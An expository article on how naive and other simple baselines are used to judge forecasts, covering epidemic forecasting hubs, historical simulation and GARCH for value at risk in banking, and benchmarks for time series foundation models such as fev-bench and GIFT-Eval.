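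*Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* (Sherratt et al., 2023) covers 52 weeks of forecasts from 48 models. With each model counted once per country and horizon, the ensemble scored better than 83% of the competing forecasts for cases and 91% for deaths. Its accuracy declined over the four-week forecast horizon for cases but held steady for deaths. Sherratt and colleagues note that their choice of baseline affects the scores and that the right choice for epidemics isn't obvious.

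### Influenza hospital admissions

The baseline was harder to beat for influenza. In the 2021–22 season, FluSight switched its target to hospital admissions with laboratory-confirmed influenza. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis, Webber and colleagues, 2024) found that only 6 of 23 models beat the baseline in the first season and 12 of 18 did in the second.

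The first season was mild, which favors a forecast that repeats the last value, and the teams had little past data on the new target. Either could explain the poor results, but two seasons are too few to separate their effects.

On 5,060 influenza forecasts in *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation* (2025), the naive forecast had an average WIS of 22.3 and the ensemble 19.6, a skill of 12%. A model that fits a smooth curve to recent admissions scored 30.0, 35% worse than the naive forecast. Extending a curve is risky near a peak because the forecast keeps climbing after admissions have started to fall.

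The ensemble ranked second among the FluSight models in 2021–22 and fifth in 2022–23. It could not improve much on the best models because their errors are correlated, a problem that *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examines for COVID-19 forecasts. If $n$ point forecasts have errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has correlation $\rho$, the error of their average has variance

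$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

Averaging 20 models whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 lowers the typical error by only 10%, whereas it would lower it by 78% if the errors were uncorrelated. Models that are all fitted to the same admissions data, and all miss the same turning point, are closer to the correlated case.

Nobody knows before the season which model will be best. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* reports that the ensemble was among the top forecasts every year. Teams that had taken part for more years also tended to be more accurate.

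### The 2024–25 and 2025–26 seasons

The hubs now operate as routine services. The US COVID-19 hub asks for forecasts of hospital admissions, according to the CDC's *Behind the Model*. Its European successor, RespiCast, covers influenza-like illness and acute respiratory infections in 26 countries. In *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators*, which covers the winters of 2023–24 and 2024–25, the ensemble beat both a last-value baseline and the individual models in most countries and most forecasting rounds.

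For the 2025–26 season, *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (2026) compared FluSight forecasts with prices on Polymarket, where people bet on the cumulative rate of influenza admissions in the United States. The markets did worse, even though the scoring format favoured them by using their own ranges of outcomes. The FluSight quantiles had to be converted to fit those ranges.

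The "simple baselines" in that paper's title are, for influenza, the FluSight models and their ensemble, so the result is little evidence of how either would compare with a naive forecast. The hub baseline would not work on cumulative totals, because a total can't fall and symmetrised changes would give falls half the probability. A forecaster would have to simulate the weekly counts, remove the negative ones and add the rest to the total so far.

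### Ten baselines compared

How many models beat the baseline depends on the baseline, and Stapper and Funk (2025), in *Mind the Baseline*, measured by how much. They evaluated ten kinds of baseline on data from COVID-19 and influenza hubs. The manual for their software, epiforecasts' *R Interface to ForecastBaselines.jl* (2025), lists ten models:

| Model | What it forecasts |
|---|---|
| Constant | The last value |
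| Marginal | The mean of past values, or of the most recent ones |
| KDE | A smoothed distribution of past values |
| LSD (last similar dates) | Values from around the same date in earlier seasons |
| OLS | A straight line or curve through past values |
| IDS (increase, decrease, stable) | A continuation of the recent direction |
| STL | A trend plus a seasonal pattern |
| ARMA | A weighted sum of past values and past errors |
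| ETS | Exponential smoothing, with optional trend and season |
| INARCH | A count whose expected value depends on past counts |

The software can add bootstrapped errors to any of these forecasts. It has an option to make the errors symmetric, which is off by default, and several ways to prevent negative counts. The hub baseline is roughly the constant model with the symmetry option turned on.

For influenza, between 10% and 93% of submitted models beat the baseline, depending on which baseline Stapper and Funk used. A hub could therefore report from the same forecasts that nearly all its models are useful or that hardly any are. By comparison, 26% of models beat the hub baseline in one of the two seasons that Mathis and colleagues studied, and 67% did in the other.

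The 10% figure also means that one simple method was more accurate than about 90% of the submitted models. That method was picked in hindsight as the best of ten baselines, which gives it an advantage over any single baseline chosen before the season, so the result is weaker evidence against the submitted models than it seems. Such a comparison is also fair only if the baseline uses the counts available at the time, without later corrections.

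No baseline met all of Stapper and Funk's criteria. The well-calibrated baselines did not necessarily forecast well, which is also true of climatological forecasts.

The choice of baseline also changed the order of the models. That may seem impossible, since dividing every model's average loss by the same number leaves the order unchanged. But it can happen if the evaluator first computes a ratio for each week or place and then averages the ratios. Suppose two models have these losses:

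| | Week of growth | Week near the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 20 |
| Model B | 80 | 10 |
| Last-value baseline | 100 | 20 |
| Seasonal baseline | 50 | 50 |

Against the last-value baseline, the average loss ratio is 0.75 for model A and 0.65 for model B, so B ranks first. Against the seasonal baseline, the ratio is 0.70 for A and 0.90 for B, so A ranks first. Comparing total losses would favour A with either baseline. Missing forecasts can also change the ranking if each model's loss is divided by the baseline's loss on a different set of weeks.

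### Whether influenza needs a seasonal baseline

Influenza returns almost every winter, but the hub baseline assigns equal probability to a rise and a fall in admissions, even in early December. A model can outperform it just by predicting that admissions rise in December and fall in March. A seasonal baseline would remove this advantage. *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research*, a set of guidelines from 2020, lists seasonal averages as one suitable benchmark and recommends that researchers justify their choice of benchmark.

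FluSight used a historical baseline in earlier years, when the target was the share of doctor visits for influenza-like illness. ContagionLive's *Flu Forecasting Models Consistently More Accurate Than Historical Baseline Models* reports that most models consistently beat this baseline one and two weeks ahead, but fewer did three and four weeks ahead. This is expected because a historical average is as good four weeks ahead as one week ahead, while the current count becomes less useful.

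Suppose that admissions grow at a constant rate, and that this season has the same shape as the last but started $s$ weeks earlier. Repeating the latest count gives a forecast that is $h$ weeks behind, where $h$ is the horizon. Repeating last year's count for the target date gives one that is $s$ weeks behind. The latest count is therefore more accurate when $h < s$, whatever the growth rate. For example, if admissions grow by 50% a week and the season starts three weeks early, last year's count is too low by a factor of 3.4. The latest count is too low by a factor of 1.5 one week ahead and 5.1 four weeks ahead.

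Another option is to multiply the latest count by last year's growth over the same weeks. This forecast is exactly right while both seasons are growing at the same rate, even if one started earlier. It fails at the peak because it predicts growth for three weeks after this year's admissions begin to fall.

There are also practical objections to a seasonal baseline. When FluSight introduced hospital admissions as a target in 2021, there was almost no history from which to compute an average, and the pandemic had nearly eliminated influenza the winter before. A last-value baseline needs only a few weeks of data and works for a new disease. If it stays the same every year, a change in relative WIS at least can't come from a change in the baseline's definition. (It can still come from an easier season.)

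Fixing the baseline in advance also prevents researchers from choosing one that makes their results look better. The German and Polish COVID-19 hub registered its evaluation plan beforehand, with a single baseline that repeats the last value. According to *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, the organisers later added two others because they saw a need for references that were simple but "not completely naive". One was exponential smoothing, and the other multiplies the latest count by its ratio to the previous week's count. For the weekly counts 100, 120, 150 and 140, this rule forecasts 131 for next week. A week earlier, it would have forecast 188, when the actual count was 140.

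A hub can do the same for influenza by still measuring scores against the old baseline and adding a seasonal forecast to the comparison. If the seasonal forecast had a relative WIS of 0.90 and the ensemble 0.88, the ensemble would still be 12% better than the hub baseline, but readers could see that it was only 2% better than a forecast that uses little more than the calendar.

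## Market risk: past returns resampled around today's price

Banks use a bootstrapped naive forecast, which they call historical simulation, to estimate how much money they could lose on their investments. They take today's price as the random-walk forecast and apply a randomly chosen past return to it to simulate tomorrow's price. Electricity forecasters also use the name historical simulation for resampling errors around better point forecasts.

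### Historical simulation and value at risk

A return is the relative change in a price from one day to the next. If today's price is $p_T$, the return of past day $i$ gives the simulated price

$$p^*_{T+1} = p_T \cdot \frac{p_i}{p_{i-1}} ,$$

which is the same as resampling the errors of a random-walk forecast on the log scale. For a whole portfolio, the bank works out what its present holdings would have gained or lost on each past day. Its actual past profits would not do, because it held other things then. All assets get their returns from the same day, which keeps their tendency to move together.

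Relative changes don't work well for quantities that can be negative, such as interest rates. If a rate rises from −0.5% to −0.4%, the relative change is −20%, which has the wrong sign. *On the modeling assumptions of Historical Simulation for Value-at-Risk* (2026) analyses a "displaced" version, which adds a constant to the rate before calculating the relative change.

Banks usually report one quantile of the simulated distribution. The 99% value at risk, or VaR, is the loss that the portfolio should exceed on only 1% of days. It is the negative of the 0.01 quantile of tomorrow's profit, so the pinball loss at level 0.01 is a proper score for it.

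Suppose a portfolio is worth 1,000,000 euros and the four lowest of the last 250 returns are −6.0%, −3.2%, −3.0% and −2.6%. Lee and Scholtes's rule takes the third-lowest return as the 0.01 quantile, so the VaR is 30,000 euros. (Some conventions would place the quantile between the second-lowest and third-lowest returns.) The standard error of this estimate is about 10% of the VaR if returns are independent draws from a normal distribution, and 23% if the distribution is instead Student's t with three degrees of freedom.

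Suppose that prices fall by 15% tomorrow. The third-lowest return is then −3.2%, so the VaR per euro invested rises by only 7%, even though the fall was five times the old VaR. *The Hidden Dangers of Historical Simulation* (Pritsker, 2001) describes how this happened in October 1987. The US stock market crashed on the 19th, but the next day's VaR from 250 returns was almost unchanged because the second- and third-lowest returns before the crash had been close together.

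A longer record makes the quantile steadier. Gurrola-Perez and Murphy (2015), in *Filtered historical simulation Value-at-Risk models and their competitors*, describe a typical large bank of the late 1990s that used 1,000 days of returns and took the tenth-worst loss. The longer record halves the standard error, but the estimate reacts even more slowly.

### Why the centre is hard to improve

If traders could tell that a price would rise tomorrow, they would buy today, and the price would rise at once. The price changes that remain are mostly unpredictable. Exchange rates are the best-known case. In 1983 the economists Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff found that the models of the 1970s, which used variables such as interest rates and the money supply, forecast exchange rates no better than a random walk. They suspected that the relationships in the models change over time, and the Dallas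 Fed (2008) notes that economic policy in many countries had been changing since fixed exchange rates collapsed in the early 1970s.

The result has held up well at short horizons. At horizons over two years, the models appeared to beat the random walk, and Rogoff later asked of the newer evidence whether the glass was "10 percent full or 90 percent empty". But these successes may be partly illusory. In *Forecasting the U.S. Dollar in the 21st Century*, Engel and Wu (2023) found that the level of the dollar seemed to predict its later changes, but little evidence against a random walk remained once they corrected for small samples. When a predictor moves slowly and the horizon is long, a correlation can arise by chance, because a few decades of data contain only a handful of non-overlapping long periods.

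The evidence is a little more favourable to economic models for predictive intervals. Wang and Wu, in *The Taylor Rule and Forecast Intervals for Exchange Rates*, studied ten currencies and found that the models generally gave narrower intervals than the random walk at equal coverage. However, narrower intervals with the same average coverage can still have a worse interval score, as in Gneiting and Raftery's simulation.

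Even a real improvement in the forecast's centre would change the distribution very little. If a model explains a share $R^2$ of the variance of normally distributed price changes, it multiplies the CRPS by $\sqrt{1 - R^2}$. Explaining 2% of the variance, which could be worth a lot to a trader, lowers the CRPS by 1%. If a share index gains 0.04% on an average day and its returns have a standard deviation of 1%, including that growth in the forecast lowers the 99% VaR from 2.33% to 2.29%.

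### Volatility and GARCH

The spread of returns is much easier to predict than their direction, because large price changes tend to follow large ones. The usual model is GARCH (generalized autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity), which the economist Tim Bollerslev introduced in 1986. Its simplest form calculates the variance $h_t$ of today's return from yesterday's variance and yesterday's squared return:

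$$h_t = a_0 + a_1 r_{t-1}^2 + b_1 h_{t-1} .$$

With $a_1 = 0.1$, $b_1 = 0.85$ and a long-run standard deviation of 1%, a 4% rise or fall on a day when the standard deviation is at its long-run level increases the next day's standard deviation to 1.58%. The extra variance then shrinks by 5% a day on average, so half of it is gone after about 13 days.

Knowing the volatility improves VaR more than it improves the CRPS, because VaR depends on the far tail. In the earlier example with standard deviations of 1 and 3, it lowered the CRPS by only 5.6%, but it lowers the expected pinball loss at level 0.01 by 27%. The correct 99% VaR is 2.33 on quiet days and 6.98 on volatile ones, whereas historical simulation would settle at 6.16 on both. Losses would exceed 6.16 on 2% of volatile days and almost never on quiet ones. Knowing the volatility also lowers the average VaR by about a quarter.

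### How slowly historical simulation reacts

Pritsker calculated how often the VaR from historical simulation fails to rise when risk does, assuming returns follow a GARCH model with normal noise. If today's variance is at its long-run level, tomorrow's is higher whenever today's return is more than one standard deviation from zero, which happens on 32% of days. But the historical VaR can rise only after a loss larger than the VaR itself, which happens on 1% of days if the VaR is correct. So on 31% of days, risk rises and the estimate does not.

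Together, these omissions can cause large errors. Pritsker simulated 200 years of daily returns for each of several currencies, using GARCH models fitted to real exchange rates, so the true VaR was known every day. The historical estimate was typically off by about 25% of the true VaR. For the British pound, it was too low by 40% to 100% during one period of about fifty trading days.

The errors in the VaR would hardly have shown up in an ordinary coverage check. Losses exceeded the 99% VaR on 1.5% of days, not far from the intended 1%. These misses clustered, but the correlation between a miss on one day and a miss on any of the next six was only 0.02 to 0.03. Pritsker's formula implies that a test would need about 13 years of daily data to detect correlations of 0.025. The errors in the VaR itself, which a bank cannot observe, still had a correlation of about 0.5 with those 50 days earlier.

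Giving recent returns more weight, as Lee and Scholtes suggest for forecast errors, solves only part of the problem. With weights that shrink by 1% per day, the VaR of a portfolio of US shares jumped to the full size of the 1987 crash the next day. But the VaR of a portfolio that bet against those shares did not move, because that portfolio had made a large profit in the crash. Its VaR rose only after the market partly recovered over the next two days and the portfolio lost money. Weighted historical simulation still responds only to large losses, while a GARCH model also responds to large gains.

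### Filtered historical simulation

Filtered historical simulation combines a volatility model with resampling. Two articles proposed it in 1998, one by Barone-Adesi, Bourgoin and Giannopoulos and the other by Hull and White, in *Incorporating volatility updating into the historical simulation method for value-at-risk*. The procedure is:

1. Fit a volatility model, such as GARCH, and use it to estimate the volatility $\sigma_i$ of each past day.
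2. Divide each past return by the volatility of its own day. This gives standardised returns, which should no longer cluster.
3. Draw a standardised return at random and multiply it by the volatility forecast for tomorrow, $\sigma_{T+1}$.
4. Apply the resulting return to today's price.
5. For longer horizons, put the simulated return into the volatility model to get the next day's volatility, then return to step 3.
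6. Repeat the whole path several thousand times and read off the quantile.

One day ahead, each past return $r_i$ becomes

$$r^*_i = \frac{\sigma_{T+1}}{\sigma_i}\, r_i .$$

This is the earlier method of dividing errors by the typical spread at their hour, except that the spread now changes every day. It can change how past losses rank by size. If volatility today is 1%, a 3% fall on a day with 2% volatility becomes a 1.5% fall, while a 1.8% fall on a day with 0.6% volatility becomes a 3% fall and may now set the VaR.

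Barone-Adesi, Giannopoulos and Vosper (1999), in *VaR Without Correlations for Portfolios of Derivative Securities*, give an example with a German government bond future in February 1996. They draw the standardised return of 13 January 1994 (−1.156) and multiply it by a volatility forecast of 0.589% to get a shock of −0.68%. The volatility model then raises the second day's volatility to 0.611%. Simulated paths can therefore contain turbulent stretches, which independent draws of raw returns would rarely produce.

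Hull and White tested their version on nine years of daily data for 12 exchange rates and five share indices, and reported a substantial improvement over the usual forms of historical simulation. Both the volatility adjustment and the resampling seem to matter. In a small comparison, Tian (2025), in *Comparative Evaluation of VaR Models*, found that losses exceeded the VaR far too often with plain historical simulation and with GARCH using a normal distribution. Combining GARCH with resampled returns gave better coverage.

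The method still cannot draw a standardised return larger than any in its record. Pritsker tested it under ideal conditions, with the true GARCH parameters and 500 days of data. Its 99% VaR at a ten-day horizon was too low about two-thirds of the time, by around 10% on average. About 4% of ten-day paths should contain at least one shock outside the range of the 500 past ones, and those paths strongly affect a 1% quantile. For real portfolios, Barone-Adesi, Giannopoulos and Vosper (2002), in *Backtesting Derivative Portfolios with Filtered Historical Simulation (FHS)*, found the VaR too high for interest-rate swaps at long horizons and too low for options and futures at short ones.

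Gurrola-Perez and Murphy point out that rescaling also assumes the 1% quantile stays a fixed multiple of the volatility. If the tail lengthens while ordinary price changes stay the same, the rescaled returns won't reflect it. Clearing houses use VaR to decide how much collateral traders must post, often by the next morning. Gurrola-Perez and Murphy object that if the method reacts quickly, traders must post more cash just when markets are under stress and cash is hard to raise.

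### Banks' own models against GARCH

Berkowitz and O'Brien (2001), in *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?*, obtained the daily trading profits and 99% VaR forecasts of six large US banks, mostly from January 1998 to March 2000. The banks' models covered thousands of risk factors and tens of thousands of positions. Berkowitz and O'Brien compared these models with a GARCH model of each bank's total daily profit. The GARCH model used no information about what the bank held.

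They did not publish a pinball loss, but it can be calculated from their averages. At level 0.01, it is one hundredth of the average of actual profit minus the VaR limit, plus the average loss beyond the limit, counting days without a miss as zero. The table gives VaR in standard deviations of each bank's daily profit. A correct model should have about six misses per bank, or seven for bank 5.

| Bank | Average VaR, bank | Average VaR, GARCH | Misses, bank | Misses, GARCH | Pinball loss of GARCH |
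|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.87 | 1.21 | 3 | 6 | 23% lower |
| 2 | 1.74 | 1.42 | 6 | 6 | 22% lower |
| 3 | 4.41 | 1.41 | 3 | 13 | 33% lower |
| 4 | 5.22 | 1.35 | 0 | 4 | 63% lower |
| 5 | 5.62 | 2.10 | 1 | 12 | 40% lower |
| 6 | 1.72 | 2.40 | 3 | 2 | 3% higher |

GARCH had the better overall score for five of the six banks, mainly because its VaR was lower. Its coverage was also closer to the target, with misses on 1.2% of days compared with 0.4% for the banks.

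The evidence on whether misses cluster is mixed. Fourteen of the banks' 16 misses, but only 20 of the 43 GARCH misses, came between August and October 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and a large hedge fund nearly collapsed. For most of the banks with misses in those months, the GARCH VaR rose 80% to 250% from its level in the preceding three months, while the banks' own figures changed by −20% to +30%. Yet a formal test found dependence between misses on consecutive days for two banks under each method.

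The comparison somewhat favours GARCH. Its first 165 forecasts for each bank used parameters estimated from those same days. The reported profits also included fee income, which the banks' VaR left out, and regulators required the VaR to reflect at least a year of data. Supervisors penalised a bank for having more than four misses in 250 days but not for having too few. Even a perfect model would have more than four in about 11% of such periods, so banks had a reason to set their VaR high.

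O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, found that large banks' VaR was again very conservative before the 2008 financial crisis, but that during it losses exceeded VaR too often and in clusters. During the crisis, GARCH was the most accurate of the alternatives they tested. Tran, Gilder and Joseph, in *Value-at-Risk at Commercial Banks Before, During and After Financial Crisis*, found with data from seven banks that historical simulation did well in normal markets, while GARCH with a heavy-tailed distribution was better in crises.

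### Machine learning and pretrained models

A more flexible model does not necessarily forecast the tails better. Schmitt (2026), in *Taming Tail Risk in Financial Markets*, forecast the 99% VaR of the US stock market on 1,751 days from 2018 to 2024. He compared historical simulation over 500 days, GARCH with Student's t distribution, and gradient boosting, a machine-learning method that adds up many small decision trees. He also corrected each forecast by adding a conformal margin based on that method's past errors, with more weight on recent ones.

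| Forecast | Misses | Average VaR | Misses after correction | Average VaR after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical simulation | 1.83% | 3.41% | 0.86% | 4.93% |
| GARCH | 1.94% | 2.60% | 0.86% | 3.25% |
| Gradient boosting | 4.05% | 1.98% | 0.91% | 3.75% |

Without the correction, all three failed a test of coverage and a test of whether past information could predict the misses. Gradient boosting had by far the worst coverage. The correction fixed the coverage of all three, but only GARCH then passed the predictability test. The corrected GARCH forecast missed as often as historical simulation, but its VaR was 34% lower and its misses were less predictable. At the 97.5% level, however, its misses were predictable too.

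Pretrained models have done better on coverage than on overall scores. In *Time-Series Foundation AI Model for Value-at-Risk Forecasting*, Goel, Pasricha and Kanniainen (2024) tested TimesFM, a Google model trained on about 100 billion data points from other fields, on the shares of 91 large companies from 2015 to 2023. They compared it with historical simulation over 512 days, several GARCH models and GAS, a model that updates the VaR directly after each return, among others. After further training on share returns, TimesFM came closest to the intended number of misses. On pinball loss it only matched GAS, and without the extra training it did clearly worse than the best econometric models. The original version of TimesFM outputs only the quantiles from 0.1 to 0.9, so it was not built to forecast a 1% tail.

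Other new methods show similarly modest gains. For ten-day forecasts, *Standard and stressed value at risk forecasting using dynamic Bayesian networks* (2025) found that models linking many variables in a network of conditional probabilities performed about as well as historical simulation. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) tested pretrained models on volatility without further training. TTM was the most accurate. Sundial, which has about 150 times as many weights, was only about as accurate one day ahead as a standard regression on past volatility. Filtered historical simulation can also use better volatility forecasts directly. *A machine learning approach to volatility forecasting* (2026) does this by forecasting volatility with machine learning and taking the shape of the distribution from past returns.

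*Heads, Not Backbones* (2026) examines the centre of a forecast separately from its distribution, using monthly returns of the S&P 500 share index. When networks forecast a single number, switching network designs changed the CRPS by less than 1%. Networks that output a mixture of normal distributions scored better at every horizon, and their advantage over a single normal distribution came mostly from crises. A simple trading strategy based on the forecasts still lost money.

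## Benchmarks for time series foundation models

A time series foundation model is a neural network that is trained once on a large collection of series and can then forecast new series without retraining. TimesFM is one example. DeepNPTS is not, because users have to train it on the data they want to forecast. Zhang, Ansari and colleagues (2026), in *From Big Time Series Forecasting to Foundation Models for Structured Data*, describe these models as learning temporal patterns that many series share. The usual evidence for their accuracy is how much they improve on a seasonal naive forecast.

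According to its model card, Google Research's *TimesFM 3.0 (PyTorch)*, the latest version of Google's model reads the past of a series in patches of 32 values, passes them through 20 layers, and forecasts in blocks of 64 steps. Like most time series foundation models, it outputs quantiles directly, although a few draw simulated outcomes instead. A bootstrapped naive forecast takes its spread from the past errors of one series, whereas a foundation model can use what usually followed similar histories in other series.

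### How three benchmarks score forecasts

*GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) tests models on 97 combinations of dataset, frequency and horizon. It divides each model's CRPS by that of the seasonal naive forecast. It also ranks the models on each combination and averages the ranks.

Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *fev-bench*, use 100 tasks, 46 of which include covariates, meaning additional variables such as weather or promotions. Their main loss is twice the pinball loss at the nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9. To remove the units, they divide it by the average absolute error of the seasonal naive forecast on the past of the same series. Their point score, the mean absolute scaled error, divides the absolute error by the same number. If $E_r$ is a model's loss on task $r$ and $B_r$ is the baseline's, the skill over $R$ tasks is

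$$\text{skill} = 1 - \left(\prod_{r=1}^{R} \frac{E_r}{B_r}\right)^{1/R} .$$

This is one minus the geometric mean of the loss ratios. (To limit the influence of extreme results, fev-bench keeps each ratio between 0.01 and 100.)

*TS-Arena* (2025) describes a live platform for forecasting energy series. Participants must submit each forecast before the first value it predicts exists, which gives them between 14 and 59 minutes after a round opens. The platform compares the models' average point errors in each round and converts the wins and losses into Elo ratings.

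| | GIFT-Eval | fev-bench | TS-Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 97 | 100 | 14 challenges, with a new round every day |
| Data | Fixed, seven domains | Fixed, seven domains | New energy data |
| Score for distributions | CRPS | Quantile loss, levels 0.1 to 0.9 | None |
| Quantiles of the seasonal naive forecast | Gaussian or resampled | Probably Gaussian | None |

### Where the baseline's quantiles come from

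TS-Arena scores only point forecasts, so its baseline needs no quantiles. Shchur and colleagues do not explain how their baseline gets its quantiles, but it probably uses a Gaussian distribution. They took their classical models from StatsForecast, a library that includes a seasonal naive forecast. According to Nixtla's *Models*, the library's main methods produce their own intervals unless the user asks for conformal ones. Nixtla compared Conformal Seasonal Pools with a seasonal naive forecast that had Gaussian intervals. AutoGluon, which shares developers with fev-bench, also uses a Gaussian distribution.

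The published scores show that at least one of fev-bench's naive forecasts is more than a point forecast. When all nine quantiles are the same number, the average quantile loss equals the absolute error. If every naive forecast were built that way, the random walk would have the same skill on both measures, but its skill is −16.7% on the point score and −45.4% on the quantile score.

For GIFT-Eval, Aksu and colleagues cite Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's textbook, which describes both Gaussian and bootstrapped intervals. The GIFT-Eval results suggest that the intervals widen with the horizon. The random-walk forecast's CRPS was 1.20 times the seasonal naive forecast's at short horizons and 2.11 times at long ones, while the ratio of their percentage errors rose only from 1.10 to 1.35. Gaussian intervals and bootstrapped intervals from simulated paths both widen in this way, so we can't determine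 from the scores which were used.

A model's skill depends on the baseline it is compared with. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.70 and a Gaussian seasonal naive forecast has a loss of 1.00, which gives the model a skill of 30%. If resampling the errors lowers the baseline's loss to 0.93, the same model's skill falls to 1 − 0.70/0.93, or 25%.

Changing the baseline cannot reorder the models when the ratios are averaged with a geometric mean, because the change multiplies every model's average ratio by the same factor. (The order changed in the epidemic example because the evaluator used an arithmetic mean.) But a new baseline does change every skill score. If its loss were 7% lower than the old baseline's on every task, a skill of 47% would become 43%.

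The widening of the intervals may matter more than the shape of the distribution. Ten fev-bench tasks forecast hourly data 168 hours ahead, or seven daily seasons. If such a series follows a fixed daily pattern plus independent normal noise, the textbook formula again widens the intervals even though the errors do not grow. By the seventh day, the intervals are $\sqrt7 \approx 2.6$ times as wide as they should be. This raises the quantile loss by 34% on the seventh day and by 16% on average over the week.

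### Results for the leading models

Google released TimesFM-3 on 31 August 2026. Google Research's announcement, *TimesFM-3*, reports that the model ranks first among pretrained models on GIFT-Eval, fev-bench and TIME, a newer benchmark with 50 datasets. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report on a competing model, is consistent with this. In September, TabPFN-3.5 ranked sixth of 29 methods on fev-bench, behind TimesFM-3, two variants of Amazon's Chronos-2, TiRex-2 and Toto-2.0. TabPFN-3.5 is a general model for tables, and its developers gave it no special training on time series.

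Several models can rank first on a leaderboard at once, because its filters change which models are compared. Before TimesFM-3 came out, IBM Research reported that its PatchTST-FM-r1 led GIFT-Eval's probabilistic ranking "among replicable, non-agentic models without data leakage".

Shchur and colleagues give detailed scores for 21 methods, and Chronos-2 was the most accurate. TimesFM-3's first place on fev-bench should therefore mean that its quantile skill is above 47%. In the table, a method's win rate is the share of comparisons with other methods, across all tasks, in which it has the better quantile score.

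| Method | Skill, quantiles | Skill, point forecasts | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 47.3% | 35.5% | 91.4% |
| TiRex | 42.6% | 30.0% | 83.3% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 42.2% | 30.2% | 79.6% |
| TFT (network trained for each task) | 32.2% | 20.5% | 51.4% |
| AutoARIMA | 21.3% | 11.6% | 41.4% |
| Combination of statistical models | 20.7% | 16.4% | 45.5% |
| AutoETS (exponential smoothing) | −26.8% | 2.3% | 33.0% |
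| Seasonal naive | 0% | 0% | 19.6% |
| Random walk | −45.4% | −16.7% | 12.7% |

Chronos-2's lead over the other models is statistically significant, while TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 are about equal. Shchur and colleagues tested this by resampling the 100 tasks, which treats them as independent. But 15 of the tasks come from one collection of server measurements, and others use the same data at several frequencies, so the real uncertainty is probably larger than they estimated.

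The skill of Chronos-2 is 12 percentage points higher for quantiles than for point forecasts. The two skills would be equal if both its errors and the baseline's were normal and both forecasts had the right spread. The gap could arise because Chronos-2 adjusts its spread to current conditions or because the baseline's spread is wrong. If every task resembled the week-ahead example, the baseline's excess width alone would give a model with a point skill of 35.5% a quantile skill of 44%. The effect is probably smaller, because many tasks have shorter horizons or series that wander, for which wider intervals are appropriate. Running fev-bench with a baseline that resamples errors from each horizon would measure the effect.

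The quantile score also ignores the forecast distribution below the 0.1 quantile and above the 0.9 quantile. A high skill score on fev-bench is therefore no evidence that a model can forecast a 99% value at risk.

### Where the naive forecast still wins

A model can have a good average score even if it does worse than the baseline on many tasks. For example, if its losses on four tasks are 0.4, 0.5, 1.2 and 1.1 times the baseline's, the geometric mean of these ratios is 0.72. The model then has a skill score of 28%, although it does worse than the baseline on half the tasks. A win rate would show this, and fev-bench reports one next to each skill score.

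The baseline's win rate of 19.6% is an average over all 20 other models, including two weaker naive forecasts. It wins less often against the leading models. On average, other models beat Chronos-2 on 8.6% of tasks, and the seasonal naive forecast, as one of the weakest, probably does so on fewer.

On TS-Arena, Chronos-2 had an Elo rating of 1289 at the end of 2025 and the seasonal naive forecast had 922. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of 367 points means the naive forecast would win about 11% of rounds. Each rating is uncertain by about 100 points, so the true share could be roughly 5% to 20%.

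The earlier model of a series that returns towards its mean shows which tasks favour the baseline. If a forecaster uses $\hat\varphi$ instead of the true share $\varphi$ that carries over, the error variance is

$$\sigma^2 + (\hat\varphi - \varphi)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(y) .$$

The naive forecast sets $\hat\varphi = 1$, so it beats a competing model only if the true share is closer to 1 than to the value that model effectively uses. This happens when deviations persist but the model forecasts that they will fade.

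Exchange rates fit this description, and the pretrained model in *TinyCast* did worse on them than the naive forecast. Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Foundations without Fundamentals* that Chronos-2's absolute error on simulated random walks was 2% higher than that of repeating the last value. Some early models also did poorly on low-frequency data. In 2024, the small and medium versions of Salesforce's Moirai had a CRPS 22% and 50% higher than the seasonal naive forecast's on GIFT-Eval's monthly series.

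Overestimating persistence does less harm in this comparison than underestimating it. By the formula above, a model that overestimates $\varphi$ still beats the naive forecast as long as $\hat\varphi$ stays below 1. *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) suggests that two foundation models overestimated persistence when it was low, possibly because much of their training data was cyclical.

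Two versions of another model, VisionTS++, ranked below the seasonal naive forecast on TS-Arena. According to the platform's *Statistical Baselines* page, such a model is "almost certainly mis-configured" or affected by a data problem. That is plausible for electricity demand, which has a strong daily cycle, but a well-configured model can also lose narrowly on a series close to a random walk.

Benchmarks could show such cases more clearly by grouping their results. *It's TIME* (2026), which introduces the TIME benchmark, splits each series into a trend, a seasonal part and a remainder, and groups series by features such as the similarity of successive seasons. This similarity is close to $\varphi$, so it should help find the series on which repeating the last season works well.

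### The dispute over statistical comparators

Hyndman (2026), in *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, accepts that foundation models have changed how organisations produce forecasts, because they no longer have to build and maintain a model for every series. But he thinks nobody has yet shown that forecasts have become more accurate in general. He relies on a 2024 article by the forecasting researcher Christoph Bergmeir, *LLMs and Foundational Models: Not (Yet) as Good as Hoped*. Bergmeir found that many papers omit statistical methods, choose them selectively or implement them badly. For example, some leave out the combination of models that made a statistical method strong.

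The developers' best reply is fev-bench, which includes automatic ARIMA and exponential smoothing models based on Hyndman's own software, as well as a combination of statistical models. All nine pretrained models beat every other method on both skill scores. Chronos-2's quantile loss was 34% lower than the combination's, and its point error was 23% lower. Part of its lead comes from covariates. On the 42 tasks where covariates change over time, its skill was 47.0% with them and 40.9% without.

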